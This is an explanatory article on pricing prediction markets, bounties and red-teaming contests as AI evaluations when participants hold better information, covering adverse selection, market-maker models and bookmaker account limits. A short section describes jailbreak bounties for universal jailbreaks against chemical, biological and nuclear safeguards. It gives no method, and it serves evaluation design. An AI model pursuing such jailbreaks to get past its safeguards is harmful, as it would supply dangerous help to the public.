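# Designing AI Evaluation Markets and Bounties for Participants Who Know More Than the Organiser

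## Markets and bounties as AI evaluations, and the participants who know more

Organisations that want to know what an AI system can do, or when a company will release the next one, sometimes pay outsiders to tell them. A prediction market pays people who bet correctly on a future event. A bounty program pays people who report a flaw, and a public red-teaming contest pays those who do best at attacking a system with its owner's permission. In each case the organiser announces terms before knowing who will accept them, and the people most eager to accept often know more about the system than the organiser does.

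Suppose a sponsor offers even odds on whether an AI lab will release its next model this month. Anyone may stake $100 on either side, and a correct bet wins $100. The sponsor knows nothing of the lab's plans and puts the chance at one in two, so she expects to break even against strangers who know as little as she does. But she loses $100 to each lab employee who has seen the launch schedule and bets accordingly. Offering worse odds helps only a little. If a correct bet wins $80 instead, each stranger loses $10 on average while each employee still wins $80. The sponsor then needs eight strangers to cover her loss to each employee, and the worse odds give strangers a reason not to bet while employees still profit.

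The sponsor in this example is the house, the party that sets the terms and pays out, like a bookmaker or a company that posts a bounty. She faces adverse selection, which means that the people who accept her offer are mostly those who know it is too generous.

In *The Market for "Lemons"*, the classic account of adverse selection, Akerlof (1970) argued that good and bad used cars sell for the same price because only sellers can tell them apart, so owners of good cars keep them. In his numerical example, every car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner, yet no car sells. At a price of $1,000, say, owners offer only the cars they value at $1,000 or less. If quality is spread evenly, those cars are worth an average of $500 to their owners and $750 to a buyer, so the buyer declines. Lowering the price leaves only worse cars on offer. Akerlof saw the same problem in medical insurance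 for people over 65, where a higher premium leaves the insurer with the applicants who are surest they will fall ill. The sponsor who cut her payout to $80 was in the same position as the insurer.

The lab employee is an informed trader, a participant with better information about the outcome than the price reflects. The strangers are noise traders, who trade for reasons unrelated to private information (Dow and Gorton, 2006). They may enjoy betting or mistake a rumour for knowledge. Black (1986), in *Noise*, explained why a market needs them. An informed trader has to consider what a willing counterparty knows. If everyone traded only on information, whichever side was mistaken would do better to decline, and little trade would take place. Noise traders accept trades anyway, and the money they lose as a group gives others an incentive to gather information.

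### Event contracts, and why the price reads as a probability

Most modern prediction markets offer event contracts, which pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. Settlement is the decision, from a named source, on which contracts pay. On an exchange such as Kalshi or Polymarket, the two largest, people trade these contracts with one another or with a market maker, a person or program that always offers to buy and sell at prices it sets. The spread is the gap between the market maker's selling price and its buying price.

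The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of futures exchanges, distinguishes this arrangement from sports gambling, where the gambling company controls the odds. According to its *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), trading on CFTC-registered prediction markets exceeded $25 billion in 2025.

*Prediction Markets Need Informed Traders*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by business law professors Todd Haugh, John Holden and Matthew Turk, gives the example of a Kalshi contract on whether 2026 would bring more tech layoffs than 2025. The contract traded at $0.91, so a buyer gains 9 cents if the answer is yes and loses 91 cents if it is no. Buying therefore makes money on average only if the chance of a yes is above 91%. People who think the chance is higher have a reason to buy, those who think it is lower have a reason to sell, and the price settles where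 the two sides balance.

Where the balance falls depends on how much each person trades. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, worked it out for traders with logarithmic utility, which means roughly that a trader cares about percentage changes in wealth. Someone with wealth *y* who believes the event has probability *q*, and who faces a price *p*, buys this many contracts:

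*x* = *y* (*q* − *p*) / (*p* (1 − *p*))

A negative *x* is a sale. A trader with $1,000 who believes 70% and sees a price of 62 cents buys about 340 contracts for about $210. Purchases and sales must balance across the market. If traders' wealth is unrelated to their beliefs, they balance only when *p* equals the average belief, which is the justification for reading a price as a probability. If wealth and belief are correlated, the price is the average belief weighted by wealth.

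The formula also shows how the lab employee affects the price. Someone certain of the answer has a *q* of 1, so the formula has them spend everything. If one such employee with $1,000 joins 99 traders who have $1,000 each and think the chance is one in two, the price is 50.5 cents. If the employee has $99,000, the price is 75 cents. The simple model leaves out that real traders also watch the price and revise their beliefs, so a small amount of informed money can move the price a lot. *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities* (Macey and Enriques, 2026) cites a contract on the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize that rose from below 2% to well above 70% in the hours before the announcement.

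The market price can differ from traders' average belief. The economist Charles Manski showed that if traders are indifferent to risk and stake all they have, the price only fixes a range within which their average belief must lie. At a price of 33 cents, a buyer can buy twice as many contracts as a seller can sell with the same money, so the market balances only with two sellers for every buyer, and two thirds of traders think the chance is lower than the price. In reply, Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that when traders have more ordinary attitudes to risk and their beliefs span about ten percentage points, the price is typically within one point of the average belief, with the widest gaps at prices near 0 and 1.

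Real prices are also inaccurate at the low end. Macey and Enriques report a study by Bürgi, Deng and Whelan of more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts, in which low-priced contracts won substantially less often than their prices implied. If a contract on a rare AI accident trades at 3 cents, the true chance is probably below 3%.

Markets on AI are still small. Asterisk (2026) counted dozens of markets on which lab would have the top model on a given date, with $25 million in volume. Kalshi's weekly "best AI" contracts settle on Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. The article, written by the person who built Google's current internal prediction market, doubts that anyone choosing a model or writing a regulation could learn much from these markets, and suggests that the exchanges run them for the bettors.

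### What bounties and contests buy

A market produces a probability, whereas a bounty, a reward posted in advance for a valid report of a flaw, gives the organiser a description of a specific flaw. In an ordinary bug bounty, the company pays for a description of a security hole that its engineers can reproduce and repair. Anthropic, the AI company behind the Claude models, pays nothing for a report with too little detail to reproduce the flaw.

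A jailbreak bounty instead pays for an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to refuse. Larger payments go to universal jailbreaks, which work across a set of forbidden questions. When Anthropic used a bounty to test a prototype set of filters, it gave participants ten forbidden questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms and counted a jailbreak as universal only if the model answered all ten in detail. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeats its biology safeguards.

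In a public red-teaming contest, many people attack the same target under the same rules. The sponsor learns from the failed attempts as well as the successful ones, because the failures show how much work a success took. HackerOne hosted one such challenge and reported in *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* that 339 participants took part in more than 300,000 chats and four teams won money.

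Bounties and markets provide different information. A successful jailbreak proves that a vulnerability exists, but not how many others there are. A market price of 20 cents on "someone will jailbreak this model by June" is an estimate of the probability, but it doesn't show engineers what to fix.

### Four kinds of difficult participant

Some participants, such as a lab employee with inside information, already know the answer. *ForesightFlow* (Nechepurenko, 2026) lists several OpenAI product launches among the events that drew suspiciously well-timed bets on Polymarket. A researcher who already has a working jailbreak when a company announces a prize is in much the same position. Participants can also know the answer without betraying a confidence. The CLS Blue Sky Blog post describes a 21-year-old who stood outside the Super Bowl stadium, timed the national anthem rehearsals with a stopwatch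 and reportedly made more than $50,000 betting on the anthem's length. Someone might similarly spot an unannounced AI model's name in a company's public code.

Most informed trading seems to come from lawful, diligent people like these. Gomez-Cram, in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, describes research with three colleagues on 1.7 million Polymarket accounts and $13.7 billion of trading. About 3% of accounts made persistent profits and accounted for most of the movement of prices towards the truth. According to Macey and Enriques, those accounts traded on public information, in an average of 78 markets each, while the same research flagged only 967 accounts as likely insiders, with about 0.2% of the volume. The screen looked for implausibly good records, so it could easily miss an employee who bets only once. Insiders also have more opportunity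 in a market on a launch date that a few dozen people know in advance than in one on the weather. Still, a house that barred every employee of every lab would keep losing to the 3% who trade profitably on public information.

Other participants can manipulate the outcome. A manager at the lab might hold yes contracts and bring the launch forward by two days. A trader might recruit voters on Arena, which changes the source that settles the bet but not the models. Outside AI, French authorities are investigating whether someone used a hair dryer on an airport temperature sensor to win weather bets. Trades are harder to judge when the manager both knows the launch date and sets it. He makes the price more accurate if he bets on a plan that the lab has already fixed, but if he fixes the plan to suit his bet, the price only reflects his own position. An outsider can't tell which he did from the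 trades, because the purchases are the same in both cases.

Other participants want the public to see a false answer. An investor in the lab might buy contracts on "the model will pass an outside safety test" just before the lab raises money. This is price manipulation, because he accepts a loss on the bet in order to make the market's probability misleading. If the true chance is 60% and he holds the price at 80 cents, he overpays by 20 cents a contract, or $20,000 on 100,000 contracts, which a company raising billions might consider cheap advertising. Macey and Enriques think such schemes usually fail because the manipulator's overpayment is a profit for anyone who trades against him. Past attempts on political markets mostly moved prices only briefly before other traders corrected them. But this defence needs a settlement date on which the manipulator loses his money and a better-informed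 trader to bet against him, and a small market on an obscure AI question may have neither.

The last group submits junk in the hope of payment. Most bounty programs charge nothing for a bad report, so a person with a chatbot can generate a hundred plausible reports of security flaws in an afternoon, or submit a model's harmless answer to a chemistry homework question as a jailbreak. The company then has to triage the reports, checking which ones are valid, new and serious, and this takes the same work whether or not the sender was honest. Markets largely avoid this problem because traders have to stake money on their opinions.

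### Selling bets and buying information

Informed customers reduce a bookmaker's profit, so the bookmaker has a reason to keep them out. Crooked Timber's *Even breaks* (2005) made this point early about TradeSports, a commercial prediction market of the time, arguing that insiders would improve its forecasts but that its owner had an incentive to exclude them, since few people will bet against someone who cannot lose. An exchange that earns its income from fees has a weaker incentive to exclude insiders. It does not pay their winnings, but it loses fees if the losing bettors leave.

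Someone who runs a market as an evaluation wants employees to trade because she wants to learn what they know. Roytburg (2026), in *Kalshi and Polymarket are racing to ban insider trading*, quotes Robin Hanson, an economist who helped develop the pricing rule behind many prediction markets, as saying of insiders, "You want them trading." Tom Rietz, a finance professor on the board of the Iowa Electronic Market, which has run since 1988, told the Tippie College of Business (2026) much the same, though he sees a problem for people who use a market to insure themselves against an event. Hanson accepts that organisations may use contracts to protect their secrets, but he objects to a general duty on everyone else to help keep them.

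The insider's winnings have to come from someone else's losses. Hanson gives the losers the poker player's advice to leave the table if they cannot see the fool. This is sound advice for each of them, but if they all followed it, nobody would be left to pay the insider, which is Black's problem again. Elections and football attract enough people who bet for fun to keep the informed well paid, but a question about whether a model can help with a dangerous laboratory procedure will not attract them. The evaluator then has to provide the money, as a market subsidy or a bounty, and decide how much the answer is worth.

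On that view, the sponsor in the opening example may have done well. A hundred dollars for a launch date is a bargain if she runs a testing institute and has to book staff for the week of the release, but a waste if the lab will announce the date tomorrow. She still can't tell from a single $100 stake whether the bettor has inside knowledge, because strangers bet on yes as well.

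## How a market maker prices trades against informed traders

A market maker faces the sponsor's problem with every order, because she can't tell from a single order whether the trader knows the answer. She can protect herself by quoting two prices. Buyers are more likely to turn up if the event is going to happen, because people who know it will happen buy. So she charges buyers what the contract is worth given that someone wants to buy it, and pays sellers what it is worth given that someone wants to sell.

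*Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985) derives the prices a market maker must set when some traders know more than she does. In the model, she has no costs, and competition holds her expected profit on each trade to zero. Anonymous customers arrive one at a time, and each trades one unit. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens, and the maker puts the event's probability at *p*. A share *m* of arriving customers know the outcome, and the rest are noise traders, who are equally likely to buy or sell.

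If the event is going to happen, every informed trader and half the noise traders buy, so the next order is a purchase with probability *m* + (1 − *m*)/2, or (1 + *m*)/2. If it is not going to happen, only noise traders buy, and the probability is (1 − *m*)/2. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, turns these into the chance of the event after a purchase. That chance is the ask, the price at which the maker sells:

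ask = *p* (1 + *m*) / [*p* (1 + *m*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *m*)]

The same steps for a sale give the bid, the price at which she buys:

bid = *p* (1 − *m*) / [*p* (1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)(1 + *m*)]

If *p* is one half and one customer in ten is informed, the market maker sells at 55 cents and buys at 45. Out of 100 customers, the 90 noise traders lose an average of 5 cents each, or $4.50 in all. The ten informed traders make 45 cents each, which is also $4.50, so she breaks even. If half the customers are informed, she has to sell at 75 cents and buy at 25.

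After a purchase, the old ask becomes her new estimate, and she sets the next bid and ask around it. Each purchase multiplies the odds by (1 + *m*)/(1 − *m*), and each sale divides them by the same number.

| Order | Estimate if 10% are informed | Estimate if 50% are informed |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Purchase | 55.0% | 75.0% |
| Purchase | 59.9% | 90.0% |
| Purchase | 64.6% | 96.4% |
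| Sale | 59.9% | 90.0% |

When the event is going to happen and 10% of customers know it, the estimate takes 150 trades on average to pass 95%. With 20% informed, it takes 40. Glosten and Milgrom also found this pattern in a similar example with two possible values and noise traders who ignore the price. When the share of insiders is small, doubling it roughly doubles the spread, and the price absorbs their information in roughly a quarter of the time.

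All of this requires the maker to know *m*. If half her customers are informed and she keeps quoting 55 and 45 cents, she loses about $20 on the first hundred contracts.

### When the noise traders leave

In a 1971 passage quoted in *Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity* (2022), Jack Treynor, writing under the pen name Bagehot, held that a market maker who widens her spread loses less to informed traders and makes more from everyone else. This works only while everyone else keeps trading. Glosten and Milgrom proved that some spread always lets the market maker break even if noise traders will trade at any price. If noise traders are sensitive to price, there may be no such spread.

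One of their examples can be adapted to a $1 contract. Suppose half the noise traders would buy at the fair price, fewer would buy as the price rises, and none would pay more than double the fair price. For an event with an even chance, the break-even ask is then 1/(2(1 − *m*)), where *m* is the share of traders who are informed. The ask is 55.6 cents when 10% are informed, barely above the earlier figure. It rises to 83 cents at 40% and to $1 at 50%, where nobody buys.

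Markets for contracts on rare events fail at a much lower share of informed customers. If the fair price is 5 cents, no noise trader in this example pays more than 10, so the maker earns at most a few cents from each but loses more than 90 cents to an informed buyer. Once about 12% of customers are informed, the maker can't break even at any ask price. A contract on a serious AI accident could easily exceed that share, because a few engineers would hear of the accident first.

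A closed market tends to stay closed, because insiders who cannot trade cannot move the price towards the truth. It reopens only when the insiders leave or their information gets out some other way. Glosten and Milgrom suggested that everyone might do better if the market maker could lose money on some trades and recover it on others. For instance, an exchange might give her some monopoly power in return for a limit on her spread.

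Widening the spread also drives away the informed traders an evaluator would rather keep. In Copeland and Galai's model, which *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) builds on, an informed trader stays out if his advantage is smaller than the spread. An analyst who has studied a lab's hiring and puts the chance of a launch at 53% won't pay 55 cents, but an employee who has seen the schedule will pay 75.

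### Why anyone trades at all

Without noise traders, even a very clever market maker can't expect to profit from trading. In *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, Milgrom and Stokey (1982) proved that private information alone gives people no reason to trade with each other. Their example has two bettors, here called Ann and Bob, and five possible situations. Bob pays Ann $1 if an event happens, and Ann pays Bob $1 if it doesn't. Each learns only roughly which situation they are in.

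| Situation | Event happens | Event does not happen | Ann learns it is | Bob learns it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 5% | 15% | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 5% | 5% | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 15% | 5% | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 5% | 20% | 5 | 4 or 5 |

In situation 3, Ann thinks the event has a two-thirds chance of happening and Bob thinks it has a one-third chance, so both want to bet. But Ann knows that Bob would refuse in situation 1, because he would know that the event is 80% likely. So if she learns "1 or 2" and he accepts, they must be in situation 2, where she loses three times in four. She should therefore refuse whenever she learns "1 or 2". By the same reasoning, Bob should refuse whenever he learns "4 or 5". So if Ann learns "3 or 4" and Bob accepts, they must be in situation 3, where the bet is even. If she is at all risk-averse, she declines.

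The theorem needs several assumptions. Traders must be at least weakly risk-averse and must start from an allocation that no trade could improve for everyone, which rules out betting to insure oneself. They must agree on how to interpret evidence, even if they begin with different opinions. It must also be common knowledge that everyone finds the trade acceptable, meaning that each trader knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Real bettors often break these conditions, and a market maker earns its money from the trades that result. Some bettors enjoy the bet, some read the same benchmark result in opposite ways, and few follow Ann's reasoning past the first step.

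In Milgrom and Stokey's model, traders get their information for free. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, considered traders who have to pay for it. If the price revealed everything informed traders know, nobody would pay, because anyone could learn it from the price. But if nobody paid, the price would reveal nothing, and someone would gain by buying the information. There is therefore no equilibrium without noise to keep the price from revealing everything.

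In their model, random variation in the asset's supply adds noise that hides part of what informed traders know. Traders become informed until the gain from doing so just covers the cost, so the price stays wrong by enough to pay for the research. Extra noise doesn't make the equilibrium price less accurate, because it attracts just enough additional informed traders to cancel the effect. The result assumes that each trader takes the price as given and has learned how prices relate to returns. It also assumes that information is costly, which fits an outsider who must run expensive tests on an AI model better than an employee who sat in the launch meeting.

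### How much an insider buys

Glosten and Milgrom limit each order to one unit. Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, lets a single insider choose the size of his order. In the one-auction version he knows the asset's true value *v* and orders *x* units, while noise traders together order a random amount *u*, which is negative when they are net sellers. The maker sees only the total, *x* + *u*, and sets one price for all of it:

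price = *p*₀ + *λ* (*x* + *u*), where *λ* = *σ*ᵥ / (2*σ*ᵤ)

Here *p*₀ is the maker's initial estimate, *σ*ᵥ is the standard deviation of the value, which measures her uncertainty, and *σ*ᵤ is the standard deviation of the noise traders' net order.

Two conditions determine the slope *λ*. First, the insider chooses the order *x* that maximises his expected profit, *x* (*v* − *p*₀ − *λx*), which is *x* = (*v* − *p*₀)/(2*λ*). That order pushes the price halfway to the true value. If he bought more, the higher price on his whole order would cost him more than the extra units earn. Second, the maker anticipates this and picks the *λ* that makes the price her best estimate of *v* given the total. Only one positive *λ* satisfies both conditions.

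Suppose the market maker's uncertainty about the contract's value is 10 cents and the noise traders' net order is typically 1,000 contracts. Every 100 contracts of net buying move the price by half a cent. An insider who knows that the contract is worth 10 cents more than the price buys 1,000, moves the price 5 cents on average and makes $50. If noise trading falls to 100 contracts, a 100-contract order moves the price 5 cents. Prices jump more in thin markets because the market maker has less reason to think that an order came from a noise trader.

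The insider in the thin market buys a tenth as much and earns $5, but the price is just as informative. In both cases the price reflects half of his information, meaning the remaining variance is half the original. In this model, the amount of noise trading affects the insider's profit but not the price's accuracy.

With many auctions instead of one, the informed trader splits his order into small lots, so he buys the early contracts for less than the final price he would pay for all of them if he bought at once. The market maker can't tell any one of his orders from the noise traders' orders, although over time his all go in the same direction and theirs do not. As the time between auctions shrinks to zero, his information enters the price at a steady rate, and the price fully reflects it by the close. His average profit is then twice what he would earn in a single auction, or $100 in the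 example. Trading slowly is more profitable only because no one else has his information. If a dozen employees had all seen the same schedule, each would have reason to buy before the others.

Kyle's model assumes that values are normally distributed, while a contract is worth either $0 or $1. *Insider Trading in Continuous Time* (Back, 1992) solved the continuous version for general distributions, but the simpler formula is accurate enough for a rough budget. At a price of 50 cents, the standard deviation of the payoff is also 50 cents, so an outsider who spends $20,000 testing a model needs a net noise order of about 40,000 contracts to recover the money. If each noise trader buys or sells 100 contracts at random, most of their orders cancel, so it takes 160,000 traders and $8 million of trading to produce that imbalance. The $25 million that Asterisk counted was spread across dozens of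 markets. Fewer noise traders would be needed if they followed the same rumour, because fewer of their orders would cancel.

Hiding orders from the maker raises her costs further. *The Privacy Subsidy in Market Microstructure* (Nakamura, 2026) studies exchanges that blur the order total to protect traders' privacy, while the maker still prices at her best estimate. If the blur in the $50 example is as large as the noise trading, the insider's average profit rises to about $71, noise traders' losses fall from $50 to about $35, and the maker loses about $35. A fee on trades can recover the maker's loss.

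### Reading the insider share from a bookmaker's odds

A horse-racing bookmaker sells bets but doesn't buy them. Offering odds that return $5 for a $1 stake is the same as charging 20 cents for a $1 payout. The prices of a $1 payout on each horse in a race add up to more than $1, and the excess is the bookmaker's margin. *Prices of State Contingent Claims with Insider Traders, and the Favourite-Longshot Bias* (Shin, 1992) treats this margin as protection against bettors who know the winner. The favourite-longshot bias is the tendency for unlikely outcomes to be overpriced by a larger proportion than likely ones.

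In Shin's model a share *z* of the money comes from insiders, who put it all on the winner, and the other bettors spread theirs in proportion to the true chances. If an outcome with probability *pᵢ* and price *πᵢ* wins, the bookmaker pays out (*z* + (1 − *z*) *pᵢ*)/*πᵢ* for each dollar he took in. Competition forces him to the lowest total price at which he breaks even on average, and the solution is:

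*πᵢ* = *sᵢ* × (the sum of *s* over all outcomes), where *sᵢ* = √(*z pᵢ* + (1 − *z*) *pᵢ*²)

Without insiders, each *s* equals the probability, so the prices add up to $1 and the bookmaker has no margin. With insiders, the square root raises small probabilities proportionally more than large ones. The bookmaker needs this because an insider's dollar buys many more winning tickets at long odds. Glosten and Milgrom's ask is also proportionally further above small probabilities than large ones. If 10% of traders are informed, a ticket with a 10% chance of winning costs 12 cents, a fifth more than its expected payout, while one with a 90% chance costs less than 92 cents.

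The calculation also runs backwards. Shin (1993), in *Measuring the Incidence of Insider Trading in a Market for State-Contingent Claims*, used it to estimate insider trading from posted odds. Take a bet with two outcomes priced at 83 and 23 cents, a margin of 6 cents. With two outcomes, the formula makes the gap between the prices equal the gap between the probabilities, so half the margin comes off each price, which leaves 80% and 20%. Simply rescaling the prices to add up to 100% would give 78% and 22%. The insider share is then:

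*z* = *h* (2*q* + *h*) / (*q* (1 + 2*h*))

where *h* is half the margin, 0.03, and *q* is the product of the two probabilities, 0.16. This comes to 6.2%. Uninformed bettors lose about 4% of their stakes on the favourite and 13% on the longshot, and these losses pay the insiders.

The estimate attributes the bookmaker's whole margin to insiders, including the part that pays for staff and profit, so it is more likely to be too high than too low. On an exchange, Glosten and Milgrom's model offers a way to separate the effect of informed trading from the market maker's costs and profit. If the spread only covers costs, trade prices bounce between bid and ask, so a rise tends to be followed by a fall. If the spread reflects information, a purchase raises the market maker's estimate of the asset's value, and the price has no tendency to fall back.

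The bias may also have causes other than insiders. Bettors may overestimate small chances, or enjoy a long shot enough to pay extra for it. Both explanations are consistent with the bias also appearing in parimutuel pools, where the bettors' own stakes set the odds and no bookmaker is protecting himself. The bias may also persist because correcting the price is expensive. Someone who sells a worthless contract at 3 cents has to lock up 97 cents until settlement. *Optimal Market Making in Prediction Markets* (Feil and Nendel, 2026) notes that Polymarket pays 3.25% a year on eligible positions in certain long-dated markets to reduce this cost. Without such a payment, a trader who could earn 3.25% elsewhere would give up slightly more in a year than the 3 cents he gained from the sale, so he would leave the price where it was. The overpriced cheap contracts on Kalshi are therefore weak evidence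 of insiders, and a house that applied Shin's formula to them would probably overestimate how many insiders there were.

### Contracts that end at 0 or 1

A market maker in company shares can usually sell the shares she has accumulated at close to yesterday's price. The price of an event contract may stay at 50 cents until an announcement moves it to $0 or $1. If she holds 1,000 contracts at that moment, she gains or loses $500, as much as she earns on 10,000 trades at 5 cents each. *Toward Black Scholes for Prediction Markets* (2025) points out that she also has no underlying asset to hedge the position with before settlement, and proposes new derivatives that would let makers pass on the risk of sudden changes in belief.

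Feil and Nendel calculated what a market maker should quote. Their maker weighs expected profit against the risk of holding contracts, both during trading and at settlement. If she has bought too many yes contracts, she lowers both her bid and her ask to attract buyers and put off sellers. Her holdings matter less as the price nears 0 or 1, because the outcome is then less uncertain. In simulations, she took much less risk than a maker who always quotes for the best immediate gain, and gave up only a small part of the expected profit.

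But in their model, orders depend on the time, the price and the market maker's quotes, not on what the customer knows. She can use it to manage an unlucky position in a market full of noise traders, but it would underprice the risk of a position that a lab's staff had sold her. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) brings back the market maker who can't tell who sent an order, and adds a trader who can push the price that settles the contract.

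Today's large exchanges give a market maker one defence that the older automated makers lacked. They use order books, where participants post their own prices, so she can cancel her quotes when news breaks. An automated maker keeps selling at the old price until someone has bought enough to move it. Cancelling protects her from people who read the announcement faster than she does, but not from people who knew the news before it was announced.

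### When one lab's staff know the answer

Suppose a market maker trades contracts that pay $1 if a lab releases its model by Friday. She starts at 50%, assumes that 10% of orders are informed, and accepts orders of 100 contracts. Ten employees who know the release will happen then buy one after another. If she kept her ask at 55 cents, she would lose $450. If she raises it after each purchase by the Glosten–Milgrom rule, the employees pay between 55 and 88 cents and she loses $264. If she had assumed that half of all orders were informed, she would have lost about $40, but her opening quotes of 75 and 25 cents would have put off many of the noise traders.

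She can also take cheaper precautions. Accepting only 10 contracts at a time cuts every loss by nine tenths, but makes the market less useful to anyone with an honest reason to trade. She can stop quoting before a scheduled event such as a developer conference, when a secret is most likely to exist. She can choose a question whose answer the staff don't know, such as the model's score on an outside test nobody has run yet. If the exchange lets her see who her customers are, she can limit those who keep winning, as bookmakers do.

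None of these makes trading with the employees profitable. If only employees come, the formula puts the ask at $1 and the bid at zero, and a maker who needs a profit will close. A sponsor who wants to know the launch date can keep trading because her loss is capped. Under the 10% rule, any number of employees buying 100 contracts each would cost her no more than about $321 in total, since each pays more than the one before. The logarithmic market scoring rule, a standard automated market maker, raises the odds in much the same way and lets the sponsor choose her maximum loss in advance.

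## How bookmakers identify and limit winning customers

The market maker in Glosten and Milgrom's model can't tell who sent an order, so she charges everyone for the losses that informed traders cause. A bookmaker knows his customers' names and has a record of their bets, so he can cut the maximum bet of the few who seem to know more than he does instead of worsening the odds for everyone. He may still set his odds partly to protect against insiders, as in Shin's model, but personal limits let him keep the odds good enough to attract noise traders.

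### Signs of skill

A bookmaker can record the stake, odds, market and time of each bet, and compare its odds with those its rivals were offering. A consultant's slides in the Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Notice of Meeting and Agenda* (2025) list the behaviours that get people limited, which include winning, arbitrage, courtsiding, and automated or coordinated betting. Arbitrage means betting on opposite outcomes with bookmakers whose odds differ enough to guarantee a profit. Courtsiding means betting from the venue before the bookmaker's data feed updates.

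Profit is the obvious sign of skill, but a slow one. Suppose a customer bets at odds of 2.10, meaning that a winning $1 bet returns $2.10 including the stake, on events that happen half the time. He makes 5 cents per dollar on average. But each $1 bet either gains $1.10 or loses $1, a standard deviation of $1.05, so luck swamps skill for a long time. His average profit is two standard errors above zero, a common test for ruling out luck, only after this many bets:

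*n* = (2 × 1.05 / 0.05)² = 1,764

A bookmaker learns faster by comparing the customer's odds with the closing odds, the last ones offered before the event starts. This comparison is called closing line value. By the close, news and other people's bets have corrected most mistakes in the odds. If the odds of 2.10 have shortened to 2.00, they imply a 50% chance of winning, ignoring the bookmaker's margin. The bet's expected profit was 2.10 × 0.50 − 1, or 5 cents per dollar staked, whether it wins or loses. This measure varies much less from bet to bet than actual profit does. If its standard deviation is 10 cents, the same test takes 16 bets.

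A betting experiment shows how soon bookmakers act. Kaunitz, Zhong and Kreiner (2017), in *Beating the bookies with their own numbers*, made no attempt to forecast football matches. They averaged the odds of up to 32 bookmakers and bet when one of them was much more generous than the rest:

best odds > 1 / (1 / average odds − 0.05)

If the average odds on a home win are 2.00, the rule requires odds above 2.22. Past results suggested that such a team wins about 46.6% of the time, so a bet at 2.22 makes 3 to 4 cents per dollar on average. In a simulation on ten years of closing odds, the rule returned 3.5% over 56,435 bets.

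The researchers then made 407 imaginary bets and 265 real ones of $50. The real bets made $957.50, which is 7.2% of the money staked, although the paper gives the return as 8.5%. Random betting had a 1 in 11 chance of doing as well over all 672 bets, so the profit was weak evidence of skill. Yet within months, bookmakers were holding the bets for manual inspection or refusing the full stake. One accepted about $24, and others allowed $11.11, $10.45 and $1.25, so the researchers stopped betting. The bookmakers probably identified them by the pattern of their bets, because every one was at odds well above the average, which a bookmaker can see by checking rivals' prices.

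### From a lower limit to a closed account

A bookmaker who suspects skill usually lowers the customer's stake factor, the multiplier applied to that customer's maximum bet. If most people can bet up to $1,000 on a match, someone with a stake factor of 0.05 can bet up to $50 at the same odds.

The Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Notice of Meeting and Agenda* (2026) includes a public comment from a self-described sportsbook insider, whose claim to be one is unconfirmed. By his account, a sportsbook that catches a customer winning on basketball player statistics limits him on every sport, since a person who finds one mistake can find others. The sportsbook lowers his limits in steps, perhaps to 50%, then 25%, then 10%. The cuts are harsher in obscure markets than in heavily traded ones, so the same customer might keep 75% of the normal limit on the main American football bets and 1% on women's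 college basketball. In a letter in the same file, the bookmaker Caesars describes its limits as less rigid, saying that a bet above the customer's limit often goes to a trader, who decides whether to take it.

Stake factors work because a bookmaker's expected loss is proportional to the stake. A customer with a 5% edge who places 500 bets of $1,000 costs the bookmaker $25,000 on average. With a stake factor of 0.01, the same bets cost $250. The bookmaker can also still learn from the customer's bets, because a known winner's $10 bet is nearly as good a warning of mistaken odds as his $1,000 bet was, and the bookmaker can correct the odds before anyone else takes them. Closing the account loses that warning, but it saves the work of watching someone who brings in no profit and may be looking for a way around the limit.

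The best figures on how often bookmakers restrict accounts come from Britain. *Commercial restrictions by betting operators in the UK* (Rhodes, 2025) reports data that the Gambling Commission, the regulator Rhodes headed, collected from some of the largest online bookmakers. Of 14.9 million accounts active in 2024, the bookmakers had restricted 643,779, or 4.31%, for commercial reasons. They had lowered the stake limits on about 62% of the restricted accounts and closed 52%. Because these groups overlap, Rhodes inferred that many customers have their stakes cut before they lose the account. On 19% of restricted accounts, the bookmakers left the account open but refused every bet. Several bookmakers never close accounts for commercial reasons.

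Most of the cuts are deep:

| Stake factor | Share of accounts with a reduced stake factor | Maximum bet where others can bet £1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0 and up to 1% | 22.41% | Up to £10 |
| 1% to 9% | 36.22% | £10 to £90 |
| 10% to 49% | 29.43% | £100 to £490 |
| 50% to 89% | 7.50% | £500 to £890 |
| 90% to just under 100% | 6.04% | £900 or more |

More than half of these customers could bet less than a tenth of the normal maximum, though the published shares add up to 101.6% and so are approximate.

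Restricted accounts were more likely to be in profit over their lifetime (46.78%) than active accounts as a whole (25.42%). These percentages imply that bookmakers had restricted about 8% of the accounts in profit and 3% of those in loss. The other winners were unrestricted, presumably because most had been lucky or bet little. Just over half of restricted accounts had lost money, as one would expect if bookmakers judge customers more by the odds they take than by their results.

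The share of bettors who face restrictions is higher than the share of accounts restricted, because serious bettors hold several accounts. Racing Post's *Betting account restrictions on the rise* found that 31.9% of almost 10,000 bettors surveyed had at least one account restricted in the past year, up from 25.6% in 2023. The respondents were probably keener than the average customer, since they read a racing newspaper and answered a survey on betting.

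### Massachusetts makes bookmakers explain

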